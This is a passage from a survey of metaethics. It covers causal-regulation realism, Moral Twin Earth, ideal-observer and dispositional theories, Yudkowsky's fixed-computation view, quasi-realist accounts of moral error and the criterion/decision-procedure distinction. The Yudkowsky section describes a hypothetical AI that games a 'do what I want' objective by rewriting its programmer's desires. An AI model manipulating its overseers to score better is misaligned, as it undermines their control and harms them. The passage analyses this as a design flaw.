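1. A word refers to a property if there are causes at work that tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property.
2. Such causes include workable ways of recognising clear cases, roughly true beliefs that people pass on to one another, and a habit of deferring to those who know more. Where they exist, the property "causally regulates" the use of the word.
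3. A natural property regulates the use of "good" in this way. Boyd's candidate is a cluster of things that meet human needs, among them friendship, shared work, control over one's own life, art and play. These tend to support one another, and social arrangements such as mutual respect and democracy help to hold them together.
4. So "good" refers to that property, even when the speaker has many false beliefs about it.

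Boyd draws a comparison with physics, where Newton's followers were talking about mass and energy all along, although they were badly wrong about space and time. The parent who praised obedience would be in the same position. She was wrong about obedience, but she also knew that children need food, affection and friends. Her word "good" would still refer to the right thing, because enough of what she and her neighbours said about children was shaped by children's real needs.

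On this account, when people judge well, they approve of things because those things are good. A change of opinion does not change which things are good. A change in human needs would, but that is a change in circumstances. If English speakers had used the word "good" for something else, their sentences would have meant something else, but friendship would have been just as good. The account also claims that a single property regulates everyone's use of the word, which is doubtful.

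### Moral Twin Earth

Putnam supported the causal theory with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a chemical that looks and tastes the same as H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "My glass is full of water" and her host says "Your glass is not full of water", most readers feel that the two are not really disagreeing, because her word refers to H2O and his to XYZ.

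Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use the word "good" as Earthlings do, to deliberate, criticise one another and decide what to do. But the property that regulates the word on Earth is a consequentialist one, such as producing the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it is a deontological one, such as complying with certain prohibitions whatever the consequences. An Earthling says that it would be good to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. This time most readers feel that the two really disagree. Boyd's theory implies that they do not, because their words refer to different properties.

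McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, shows that the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a moral concept, unlike "now" or "fashionable", refers to the same thing whoever uses it. The second is that people disagree in substance only if they share a concept. If both are true, the feeling that the two speakers disagree is evidence that they refer to the same property, and therefore evidence against Boyd's view.

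In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) tell a similar story in which, after ideal reflection, Martians would settle on a deontological theory and humans on a consequentialist one. If the two species met, learned each other's languages and began to trade, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morals. Horgan and Timmons call a theory chauvinistic if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's use that real disagreements count as misunderstandings.

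They also use an example from Putnam, who described a deep disagreement with a Harvard colleague. They identify the colleague as Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally impermissible. Both men had thought the matter through carefully, and more reflection seems unlikely to have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", Boyd's theory would imply that they had never disagreed about welfare.

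Boyd's good could still be a fixed target despite this. On his theory, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings can both be wrong about what is good, and neither can alter the answer by changing their minds. But there would be two targets, and it would not be a mistake to aim at one rather than the other. Horgan and Timmons doubt that a realist can avoid this by building less into the meaning of "good". If the meaning includes only what everyone accepts, for example that right acts have something to do with human flourishing, it contains too little to pick out any one property.

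### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, denies that the story is evidence. A theory of what English words mean is an empirical theory, and linguists test such theories against how competent speakers use and judge their own language. Twin English is an invented language that nobody speaks, so readers have no special authority about whether its word "good" means what ours does. But this reply also creates a problem for Boyd's side, because Putnam's original story relies on readers' judgements about an invented language too. A causal theorist who accepts Dowell's argument needs other support for the causal theory. Dowell sketches an account of competence, inspired by Ruth Millikan's work, that might provide it.

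Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, accept that the disagreement is real but deny that it requires a shared meaning. In their example, Sonya, from Earthrealm, says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, from Outworld, says that it is not. Their words may refer to different properties, so that both speak truly. Elliott and Isserow think that the two still disagree, because disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and not on the content of their sentences. David Copp and David Merli similarly suggested that people on the two planets disagree about what to do. These replies explain why the argument between Sonya and Kano is not a misunderstanding, but they do not give the two a common target, so a realist cannot yet conclude that one of them is mistaken.

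Other philosophers keep the common target by changing what fixes the reference of "good". Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, points out that people don't defer to scientists about what is good, as they do about what is water, but revise their views as their moral theories change. He concludes that the kinds that regulate moral words are moral kinds, which moral theory discovers. McPherson replies with a dilemma. If "moral theory" means whatever moral philosophers actually do, different properties could regulate it on different planets. If it means moral theory done well, Sayre-McCord has to say what fixes the reference of "well", and one can tell a new Twin Earth story about that word.

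Mark van Roojen appeals to "reference magnets", real divisions in nature that a word refers to if its use fits them even roughly. The consequentialist and the deontological properties overlap a good deal, so if there is only one real division nearby, both planets' words refer to it. McPherson objects with a variation on a case of James Dreier's, in which the Twin Earthlings have two words. One plays the same part in their decisions as "good" does in ours but tracks a different property. The other tracks the same property as ours but plays no part in their decisions or criticism. The word that guides their decisions seems the better translation of "good", which suggests that a link to the right property is not enough to give a word the same meaning.

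Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* replies to the objection on Boyd's own terms. For Boyd, "good" refers to the property that regulates people's use of the word only if their beliefs about that property tend to become truer. Väyrynen asks what would happen if both communities went on reasoning without bias. If their views converged, the likely explanation is that one property had regulated both words from the start, so Boyd's theory agrees that the words refer to the same thing. If their views never converged, at most one community would be getting closer to the truth about moral goodness, and something must explain that difference. The word may play a different role in the two communities, one of them may have begun with too many false beliefs, or one may use unreliable methods. The objection needs it to be clear that the two words refer to the same property, and Väyrynen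 argues that this is no longer clear once any of these details is added.

This seems right when views converge. Cases where they don't are harder, because Väyrynen takes from moral realism the premise that at most one community is on track. A Twin Earthling could use the same argument to conclude that the Earthlings were off track. The two would need some further fact to show which of them was right, and so would Putnam and Nozick, who seem to have had much the same concepts and methods.

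### What an ideal judge would approve

Another way to make room for error is to let goodness depend on the approval of a hypothetical person. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if any "ideal observer" would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them vividly. She has no stake in the matter and no special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out moral facts because an account of rightness would be circular if it relied on someone who already knew what was right.

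An ideal observer need not exist, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever dissolves it. Everyone alive could approve of something that an ideal observer would condemn. But Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two people could meet Firth's conditions and still react differently, perhaps because of how they grew up. On Firth's account, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so an act that divided them would not be right.

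Peter Railton used a similar device for what is good for a particular person, in essays from 1986 that he reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie with full information and no errors of reasoning would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what this adviser would want Lonnie to want, not what the adviser would want for himself. These can differ because the adviser, who already knows everything, wouldn't need a guidebook but might well want Lonnie to carry one.

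In 1989, David Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. In his sense, to value a thing is to want to want it. An addict may want a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he did not want it. Conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with the thing as imagination allows. Lewis left open who counts as "we" and admitted that people with different dispositions might have different values.

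On ideal-judge theories, things are good because the ideal judge would approve of them, which is the opposite of the answer Boyd would give to Euthyphro's question. The ideal judge therefore cannot be wrong about what is good, although everyone else can. One objection is that a sensible judge would have reasons for her approval. If she approves of kindness because it relieves suffering, then the relief of suffering seems to make kindness good, and her approval seems unnecessary. Defenders of these theories can agree that the relief of suffering explains her approval, but they add that relieving suffering counts in favour of an act only because such a judge would respond to it in this way. The standard then depends on how normal human beings respond, and their responses might change.

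### If our feelings changed

Suppose a virus altered human nature so that even well-informed and impartial people came to approve of cruelty to animals. If the good is what normal people would approve of under ideal conditions, and "normal" means whatever is normal at the time, such cruelty would become good.

Philosophers block this result by "rigidifying" a term, so that it refers to the same thing in every imagined situation. Names are already rigid in this sense. If we imagine Anna being short, we are still imagining Anna, whereas "the tallest child in the class" picks out different children in different situations. Lewis thought that "pain" was not rigid. On his account, which Horgan and Timmons quote, the word applies to whatever state plays a certain causal role, and a different state might have played it. McPherson explains that some philosophers get a rigid word for water from a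 description by adding "actual", so that "water" refers to the actual watery stuff around here. As we use the word, it then refers to H2O even when we describe an imagined world where XYZ fills the lakes.

A dispositional theorist can similarly say that the good is what we, *as we actually are*, would approve of under ideal conditions. When we imagine the virus, we judge the imagined people by our own dispositions, so their cruelty is still bad. But if the virus really arrives next year, the altered people will be actual too. The theorist therefore also needs to specify a date, such as "as we are now", and explain why that date matters.

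A rigidified standard can still allow for changes in taste. If everyone came to find chocolate disgusting, it would no longer be kind to bring a friend chocolates. A standard fixed by our present dispositions can imply this, provided we now approve of giving people what they will enjoy.

Many philosophers find the device arbitrary. The altered people could rigidify too, and by their standard our kindness to animals would be mistaken. Each side would have a target that its own changes of opinion could not move, but only because it had defined that target by its own current attitudes. Lewis worried that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze", and thought that rigidifying made this worry harder to express but did not remove it. He concluded that nothing quite lives up to what people expect of a value, but that the things we are disposed to value come near enough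 to deserve the name.

*Problems for moral twin earth arguments* reports that Sean Holland extended the Moral Twin Earth argument to theories that compare values with colours. On these theories, being good, like being red, is a matter of how things strike suitable observers. The article replies that Holland's extension depends on the theory it targets being a direct account of this kind, one that explains moral value itself by people's responses.

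A defender can also reply that anyone who complains of arbitrariness must be judging by some standard, and that it is hard to say whose standard this could be if not her own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, built an account of morality on this idea.

### Two calculators

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a problem in designing an AI. Suppose a programmer tries to give a powerful AI the principle "Do what I want", and the AI ends up scoring each possible future by how strongly he wants things in that future and how much of them there is. A future where he weakly wants X and there are 20 units of it scores 20. A future where he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of it scores 60. Anything he doesn't want scores nothing. He now wants X, which is hard to make. Y might be iron atoms, which are easy to make and very stable. The AI will get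 the best score by changing the programmer until he strongly wants iron atoms, and then making as many as it can.

Yudkowsky thinks adding rules cannot repair this design. If the score has an upper limit, the AI still has a motive to make the programmer want something it can be certain of supplying. If the AI may not change the programmer at all, it cannot talk to him, since talking to people changes them. If the rules forbid particular ways of changing him, it will look for others. A later commenter on the essay proposed scoring futures by what people wanted before anyone switched the AI on, which applies rigidifying with a date to a machine.

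Yudkowsky thinks the design fails because it makes things good by making somebody want them, and people do not judge the future that way. If they did, they would be glad to be altered to want something easy to provide. He illustrates the difference with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" and the second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?" If a faulty circuit makes the first calculator show 6, it is wrong, because the answer to its question is still 5. Whatever the second calculator shows is the correct answer to its question.

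Yudkowsky holds that people are like the calculator that adds. When they ask what they should do, they are asking something like "What will save my friends from getting hurt? How can we all have more fun?", along with perhaps a thousand other things, rather than "What will I decide to do?" Nobody can write out the whole question, much as a calculator cannot inspect its own transistors. But it is a particular question, and its answer does not depend on what anyone decides.

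In *The Meaning of Right*, an essay from the same summer, he puts this in terms of functions. "Sexy" can be a two-place function, which takes an admirer and something to admire, and its output varies with the admirer. "Right", as he uses it, is a one-place function. It takes only the situation, and its output depends on things such as whether anyone died, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but it would not be right, because the state of his brain is not an input to the function. He compares rightness with the remainder when a number of objects is divided by five. It is true that seventeen objects have remainder 2, although the objects carry no physical label with that number.

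The function includes both a person's present values and the arguments that would change her mind if she heard them, so she can regard her present values as an approximation. The parent could be wrong about obedience in this sense, even though nothing outside human minds makes her wrong.

### Toby Ord's questions

*Morality as Fixed Computation* was a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had asked whether "I should X" meant that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed, a view close to Railton's. Yudkowsky rejected this summary. In the comments, Ord then asked where each person P's own question, Q_P, comes from, and whether it is what she would want after hearing all the best arguments. He also asked whether Q_P must be tied to a particular time, since if her preferences change, either she meant something different by "should" before and after, or she was wrong at one of those times.

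Yudkowsky answered that "where does it come from" combines several questions. Human evolution and the history of ideas produced Q_P. An AI would learn Q_P by examining P's brain. P would justify any guess about what is good by appealing to Q_P, since she has nothing else to appeal to. As for dates, he treated Q_P as a starting point that includes instructions for its own revision. If P changes her mind for reasons that are valid under Q_P, she has made moral progress and kept the same frame of reference. If a hostile AI rewrites her brain, it has harmed her, and something other than "should" now directs her actions.

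Ord offered the test case of Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would bring her to value everyone's, and no argument would move her further. Ord asked whether her question, Q_Mary, is what maximises her own pleasure or what maximises the total. Yudkowsky replied that Q_Mary includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, but that "should" ought to refer to where the arguments would lead, which may well be the total. For Mary, then, his view gives the same result as Ord's summary, which he had rejected. The remaining difference is that, for Yudkowsky, Mary's starting point also determines what counts as an argument and what counts as tampering. He would normally count learning a fact as legitimate and receiving a drug as illegitimate, and he accepted that these were moral judgements.

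Ord also asked whether two good changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose Mary would now approve of changing to a second outlook, but would reject a third. Once she held the second, she would approve of changing to the third. Yudkowsky called such a sequence progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. His answer fits the history, but it weakens the claim that Mary's starting point determines which changes are improvements.

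He also conceded that the same person might reach quite different conclusions depending on the order in which she heard the arguments. For an AI, he suggested considering all the orders together and seeing how far the results agree. Where they disagree, Mary has no single answer to be right or wrong about, so the target is fixed only as far as the results agree.

### The charge of relativism

Allan Crossman, another commenter, thought that Yudkowsky was a relativist. On this view, it may be a fact that an act is good by a particular person's standards, but no one can show that one person's standards are more correct than another's without relying on one of those sets of standards. Ord agreed, and said that the technical name for the view was moral anti-realism.

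Yudkowsky treats rightness as a one-place function. He says that killing is wrong even when the killer's standards permit it, whereas a relativist would call it right for that killer. In his view, someone who acts on other standards is doing something other than what is right. In *The Meaning of Right* he imagines three people who find a pie, one of whom is a psychopath and insists on having all of it. The fair division is still a third each, whatever the three of them think is fair. He grants that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and that a machine built only to make paperclips would be unmoved. He expects human values to overlap a great deal because human minds are so alike, and he thinks that many disputes which look like clashes of values would end if people knew more and had longer to think.

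This makes Yudkowsky's view different from ordinary relativism, but much of what worried Crossman and Ord remains. On his account, whether two people are asking the same question is a fact about their psychology. If Putnam and Nozick would still have disagreed after a million years of argument, each would have been right about his own question, as the Earthlings and the Twin Earthlings are on Boyd's theory. Yudkowsky would reply that there is no further standard to appeal to. Even if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, he says, we would still have to decide for ourselves whether to obey.

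Yudkowsky answers Moore in a similar way. Asking why this huge function is right is like asking why 4 = 4, because the person who asks is already using the function to judge. She can use the rest of her morality to question any part of it, and give that part up if it fails. But if she had heard every argument, and the order in which she heard them had made no difference, she might still wonder whether she had been asking the wrong question all her life. On Yudkowsky's account she could no longer be wrong at that point, while on Boyd's she could be, if her reflections had missed the property that regulates the use of "good".

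## Whether expressivists can doubt their deepest values

Expressivists think moral judgements express attitudes, so they cannot explain a moral mistake as a false description of a moral property. Bex-Priestley (2018) compares beliefs with desires in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. Someone who believes the cat is on the mat when it is somewhere else has made a mistake, whereas someone who only wants it to be there will be dissatisfied but need not have got anything wrong.

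Suppose the parent who gave up on obedience now thinks that a child's wishes matter in themselves. Her father still thinks that obedience is good for its own sake and that a child's wishes don't matter at all. If her view is more like a desire than a belief, it is not obvious what she could mean by wondering whether it is mistaken.

### Earning the right to say "mistaken"

Ayer held that moral sentences are neither true nor false. Blackburn, who began the quasi-realist programme in 1984, thought that ordinary moral talk needed no revision and that philosophers should make sense of it. He wanted to start from attitudes alone and "earn" the right to speak of moral truth and error.

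Quasi-realists usually rely on a modest view of truth. On this view, "It is true that stealing is wrong" adds nothing to "Stealing is wrong", so both sentences express the same disapproval. Talk of moral facts works similarly. Quasi-realists can even account for the idea that morality is independent of opinion. When the parent says that humiliating a child would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, she expresses the disapproval she feels now and directs it at an imagined world where nobody shares it.

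If quasi-realists can echo everything realists say, it is hard to tell the two apart. David Lewis raised this puzzle, and Schwarz discusses it in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*. Blackburn answered that he wanted to vindicate ordinary moral practice, not philosophers' theories about it. But people's doubts about their own values are part of ordinary practice, so he must account for them.

The modest view of truth does not solve this problem. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, points out that it only lets a person restate her opinion in new words. The parent can say it is a fact that a child's wishes count, but this gives her no way to think that the facts might be otherwise. She can call her father wrong by expressing an attitude opposed to his, and she can reject her own past attitudes in the same way, but she cannot do this with an attitude she still holds.

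Blackburn's answer, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), starts from his admiration for information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. People who lack them form bad opinions, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to suppose himself exempt. So when he thinks he may be wrong, he is thinking that one of his opinions may be due to such a defect, and that he might give it up if he improved. The parent, for instance, might change her mind if she knew how children raised on her principles had fared by age forty.

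A person's idea of what counts as an improvement might change as she improves. Bex-Priestley imagines an ideal observer, Irene, who is better informed and more sensitive than he is. Irene may have her own ideal, Jon, and if Bex-Priestley trusts Irene, he should trust her about Jon. The series may end with Edna, who sees no way to improve. It may also go on forever or lead in a circle, and then the truth is whatever no further step would overturn. Bex-Priestley claims only that a person who doubts her own view is wondering whether Edna would share it. Unlike an ideal-observer theorist, he does not say that Edna's opinion makes anything true. But two people who start with different standards might not end up with the same Edna.

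### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that Blackburn's account explains many of our worries about being wrong, but thinks it fails for what he calls fundamental errors. In his terms, a belief is stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. A fundamental error is a stable belief that is mistaken.

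"Would endorse" could mean endorsing by the believer's present standards, by the standards she ends up with, or by those she has at each step. Michael Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, prefers the last reading because it leaves her no rational way to abandon a stable belief.

1. There is no kind of moral error that other people can fall into but that I can know in advance, without any evidence, that I am safe from. To think otherwise would be smug.
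2. People's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
3. On Blackburn's account, a moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to give it up.
4. If a belief of mine is stable, no improving change would lead me to give it up.
5. So none of my stable beliefs can be mistaken, and I can know this in advance.
6. I can still think that somebody else's stable belief is mistaken, because for that I only have to disagree with it.
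7. So there is a kind of error that others can fall into and I cannot, which contradicts the first premise.

Suppose the parent and her father each keep inquiring for as long as it could do any good. She reads, listens to him and remains convinced that a child's wishes count. He makes every change he would call an improvement and remains convinced that they don't. She can say that he is wrong and that no change he would accept as an improvement could correct his view. But she can't consistently say the same about herself, because she would have to mean both that her view would survive every improvement and that some improvement would remove it. Her father, if he is also a quasi-realist, will likewise conclude that she can be wrong in this way but he can't.

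The word "fundamental" is misleading here, as Bex-Priestley notes. The argument still allows the parent to doubt her deepest values. She can doubt that a child's wishes count, just as she can doubt her views on bedtimes, since an improvement might change her mind about either. But she cannot suppose both that she is wrong about the child's wishes and that no improvement would ever correct her.

### Real improvements and apparent ones

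Blackburn replied in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009) that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. Stability is about the latter, but Blackburn holds that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it. The parent's view could therefore be stable and mistaken, because there might be a real improvement that she would refuse.

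Ridge agrees that Egan slips between the two. But Blackburn's reply still implies that a belief which would survive every real improvement cannot be false. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020), describes Ava, who has written a term paper arguing that it is wrong to eat meat. She thinks that someone could be fully informed, sensitive and imaginative and still miss some moral truths, so her belief might survive all these improvements and be mistaken. Blackburn answers that a false belief can always be improved once more, by replacing it with the truth. Beddor objects that this makes the account circular, because it explains error in terms of improvement but then counts the removal of error as an improvement.

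Without that answer, any account that explains doubt in terms of what a person would think under ideal conditions implies that Ava's thought is incoherent, but Beddor thinks it is perfectly coherent. He counts Garrett Lam's 2020 paper *Making Quasi-Realists Admit of Fundamental Moral Fallibility* as a defence of such an account.

Sebastian Köhler restated the problem in 2015. Quasi-realists have to say what state of mind a realist-sounding sentence expresses, and Köhler thinks Blackburn never does this for "I might be stably mistaken." If the parent thinks her view is stable, she believes it would survive every change she considers an improvement. If she also thinks it might be mistaken, she approves of some series of changes and believes her view might not survive them. But the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements. She can easily draw Blackburn's distinction for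 somebody else's beliefs, but she cannot use it to describe her own present doubt. Köhler concludes that the doubt is inconsistent.

### "Could" and "would"

Ridge accepts that Blackburn's reply leaves a problem, but he thinks the two thoughts are consistent. For example, he is extremely confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, yet he allows that it might not, because he has not completely ruled out that a fairy would hold it up. His confidence is about situations close to the actual one, while his doubt covers every situation he has not completely ruled out.

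He applies this to his belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He may be confident that no evidence or reflection would lead him to give it up, and that a moral saint would not tell him otherwise. But he cannot reasonably be certain, because clever colleagues argue that nothing is good at all, and someone might hold that only a good will is good as an end.

If he were certain that nothing could change his mind, the contradiction would return. Ridge admits this but attributes it to the certainty. He says that anyone so sure of a substantial moral claim is already smug, expressivist or not. Bex-Priestley replies that misplaced certainty and Egan's smugness are different faults, and that only expressivism makes such certainty lead to that smugness.

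Gamester finds a more basic gap. Ridge can think that the pen would fall and that it could fail to fall, but he cannot think that it could both fall and fail to fall. Similarly, the parent can think that her belief is stable and that it could be mistaken, since there is some remote possibility in which it is unstable. But she cannot think of a possibility in which it is both stable and mistaken, though she can easily think of one for her father's belief. Bex-Priestley reaches the same result with a different argument. Expressivism commits the parent to thinking that if any of her beliefs is stable, it is true, even if she has no idea whether any of them are. He thinks no realist would accept this.

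Beddor draws on the meaning of "might" to give the expressivist the thought that Ridge's answer leaves out. On his account, someone who says "It might be raining" expresses some confidence that it is raining. Likewise, when Ava says "I might be mistaken", she expresses some confidence that eating meat is not wrong. She can keep some of that confidence even while supposing that her belief would survive every improvement.

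This requires an expressivist account of moral confidence, which Ridge's answer also needs and does not supply. Michael Smith pointed out that Ava could be fairly sure that eating meat is very wrong, or very sure that it is slightly wrong. A single attitude of disapproval that varies only in strength cannot represent both how sure she is and how wrong she thinks it is. Beddor follows a proposal by Andrew Sepielli and uses two attitudes. In a simple version, how wrong Ava thinks meat-eating is depends on how severely she would blame people for it, and how sure she is depends on how strongly she approves of blaming them. But confidence should also obey the laws of probability, and it is unclear what approving of something to degree 0.8 would mean. Beddor's developed account appeals instead to the degree to which Ava plans to react in ways such as blaming.

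If this works, it explains what Ava's doubt consists of, but not what she would have got wrong if her belief had survived every improvement and were still mistaken. A realist can say that she would have missed a moral fact.

### Lenman on smugness

Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, asks why smugness is a vice. He thinks it matters mainly when people who disagree have to live together. They need to talk, and talking is no use if one side will not change its mind or gives way to anything. The virtue lies between these extremes and requires reciprocity. A parent should not expect her father to be readier to change his mind than she is. A quasi-realist can manage this and still be confident where confidence is warranted. Lenman, for example, says he is "pretty smug" about the wrongness of torture.

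He also thinks that human beings seldom disagree fundamentally in Egan's sense. Even people in a deep dispute usually agree on a great deal, and since nobody is fully informed or fully rational, it is hard to tell that a dispute could never end. The parent argues with her father, which suggests she thinks he can be persuaded.

Lenman's example of a dispute that really could not end involves the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps rather horrible. He sees no point in calling them wrong, and says they are "just very different". He worries about people being isolated from one another, but not about being isolated from the moral truth, because he thinks it is not objective enough for that to be a real possibility.

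This concedes a lot. Gamester asks what Lenman would say if the Others came to Earth, and adds that anyone who disagrees with the Others seems committed to thinking one side is wrong, however far away the Others live. Reciprocity also concerns how the parent treats her father, but Egan asked what she can think. She might listen to him with complete openness and still be unable to make sense of the idea that he is right and her stable view is wrong.

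Horgan and Timmons, who defend a form of quasi-realism, reply that a person may reasonably keep her opinion when an equally competent person disagrees. Gamester accepts that this may be so, but thinks the first person should still allow that the other could be right.

### Accepting the conclusion

Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists are committed to the immunity Egan describes. Expressivists could avoid smugness by extending it to everyone, either because all inquiries end in agreement or because people who end up disagreeing are each right in their own way. Bex-Priestley rejects both options. He imagines a Caligula who is perfectly consistent, thinks that torture is the thing to do, and would not be reformed by any change he would welcome, and he cannot believe that this Caligula speaks the truth. Bex-Priestley therefore rejects Egan's first premise and accepts that he has a guarantee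 that Caligula lacks.

He thinks this matters little in practice. He can still doubt any of his opinions and learn from people who are better at moral inquiry. He also knows from experience that the people he meets are not like Caligula, although he could not have known it in advance. He even sees an advantage over realism, because a realist has to explain how she knows that Caligula's moral faculties are faulty and hers are not. An expressivist does not have to answer a sceptic who suggests that her moral errors are beyond correction, since she cannot coherently think that they are. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*, argues for a related advantage. People refuse to doubt some obvious moral claims even when they believe that many others disagree, and Chamberlain thinks that quasi-realism, unlike realism, can show that this is often rational.

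Perhaps the expressivist should not take much reassurance from this, since Caligula could become an expressivist and reassure himself in the same way. Bex-Priestley would say that Caligula lacks the features that make someone a decent moral inquirer. That seems right, but Caligula has his own view of what those features are.

### Equally reasonable starting points

Gamester agrees with Bex-Priestley about people like Caligula. If the parent's father is less informed, less sensitive and less coherent than she is, she has a principled reason to think he might be open to an error that she is not. But if his outlook is no worse than hers by her own standards, her only reason to treat hers as less open to error is that it is hers.

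Gamester's solution is to let both outlooks count. Each person has a set of outlooks, made up of her current one and every outlook she could reach from it by steps that each seem an improvement at the time. The set supports a judgement if, from every outlook in it, she could reach one where she accepts the judgement and no further improvement would lead her to drop it. A judgement is determinately correct if every reasonable person's set supports it, and determinately incorrect if every reasonable person's set supports its opposite. So if the parent and her father are both reasonable and would permanently settle on opposite views, there is no determinate answer to whether a child's wishes count in themselves.

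Other moral questions also seem to lack exact answers. It is fine to tap someone's shoulder to get their attention and wrong to punch it, but no precise amount of force separates the two. Who counts as reasonable is a moral question too, and Gamester's answer depends on what the parent's own inquiry would lead her to accept.

This could make many moral questions indeterminate. Gamester doubts that it would, because he doubts that reasonable people often disagree permanently. He suspects that people who think eating meat is permissible do so because of some shortcoming in information, sensitivity or coherence. If he thought that they had no such shortcoming and could never come to agree with him, he would be less confident that his own view was determinately correct. A realist who insists that there is an answer even then has to say that some reasonable people could never reach it.

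Gamester no longer privileges the parent over her father, but he still denies that inquiry from every reasonable starting point could lead to the same wrong answer. He allows for this only on the supposition that expressivism is false. The parent can say that if there are independent moral facts, she and her father may both be missing them.

### How much of the separation remains

An expressivist can keep the distinction between the good and her judgement of it for most everyday purposes. The parent can say that she was wrong about obedience, that she may be wrong now, and that changing her mind does not change what is good for her son. If Beddor is right, she can also say that her judgement might be mistaken even after every improvement. On Blackburn's account, and on Bex-Priestley's and Gamester's, her judgement can no longer differ from the good after every improvement. Yudkowsky's theory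 has much the same consequence for someone who has heard every argument.

Realists and quasi-realists also differ over what the good can explain. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, quasi-realists deny that moral facts are explanatory. Suppose the parent's judgement of what is good for children has improved over twenty years. Boyd could say that it improved partly because what is good for children had been shaping her beliefs. A quasi-realist can agree that it improved, but would explain this by what she learned about children and what she came to care about.

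## Standards of right action, decision procedures and moral heuristics

Even if the parent is right about what makes a life go well, she has to decide tonight whether her son may go camping with friends she hardly knows. She cannot work out how each answer would affect the rest of his life, so she needs some other way to choose. Philosophers distinguish between a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right, and a decision procedure, which is a method people follow to choose what to do. They have argued about this distinction mostly in connection with utilitarianism, because its criterion is so hard to apply.

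### The complaint that nobody can apply utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that an act is right if it produces at least as much well-being, counting everyone equally, as anything else the agent could have done. Consequentialists in general judge by consequences but may count goods besides well-being. Act-consequentialists judge each act by its own consequences.

In 1876 the British philosopher F. H. Bradley complained that utilitarians would have to spend their lives calculating case by case, and that this would be the death of morality. *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (Pettit, 2024) recounts how firmly utilitarians have rejected this picture. Henry Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end people consciously aim at. The legal philosopher John Austin had already denied that any sound utilitarian ever thought "the lover should kiss his mistress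 with an eye to a common weal".

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, turned this reply into a general distinction. Critics had objected that applying the theory to concrete situations leads to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales answered that they had not distinguished sharply enough between an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for making decisions. A theory can be a true account of what makes acts right even if it is useless as a decision procedure. For example, the quickest way home is whichever route takes the least time. Drivers look for it by following signs or asking a neighbour rather than by driving every route and comparing them, but the definition of "quickest" is still correct. It also explains what makes one set of signs better than another.

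The distinction removes an objection to utilitarianism but gives no reason to believe the theory. Other theorists can use the distinction too, since someone who thinks morality is mainly about respecting rights may also need rules of thumb for respecting them.

### Why calculation is a poor way to decide

A consequentialist might decide what to do by estimating the consequences of each available act. The usual method is to calculate each act's expected value by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth 5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3. Its expected value is (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × −3) = 0.2.

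To calculate which act would have the best expected consequences, a person would need to know all her options, their possible outcomes, and the value and probability of each outcome. She often can't find these things out, and when she can, it may not be worth the trouble. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. If he spends months researching them, and loses forty-five minutes every working day because he is still walking, he loses more than the better bicycle could gain him. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry, and they tend to underestimate harms to others from acts that would benefit themselves. Because everybody knows this about everybody else, nobody could trust anyone if people stole or broke promises whenever they had convinced themselves that doing so would have the best consequences, and we would all spend a good part of our time guarding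 our property.

Hooker concludes, as nearly all consequentialists do, that people should mostly follow familiar rules. They should not attack others, steal, lie or break promises, and they should take special care of their own children and friends. They should also do some good for people in general, and prevent disasters even if this means breaking another rule. The rules have to be few and simple because teaching and learning them takes time and effort.

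The best decision procedure need not be the one that most often leads to the best act. Hooker compares two procedures that each produce a thousand acts. With the first, 990 acts are the best available and 10 are disastrous. With the second, every act is slightly worse than the best available. The second may well do more good overall, even though act-consequentialism implies that all thousand of its acts are wrong.

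### Hare's two levels and Railton's objective consequentialism

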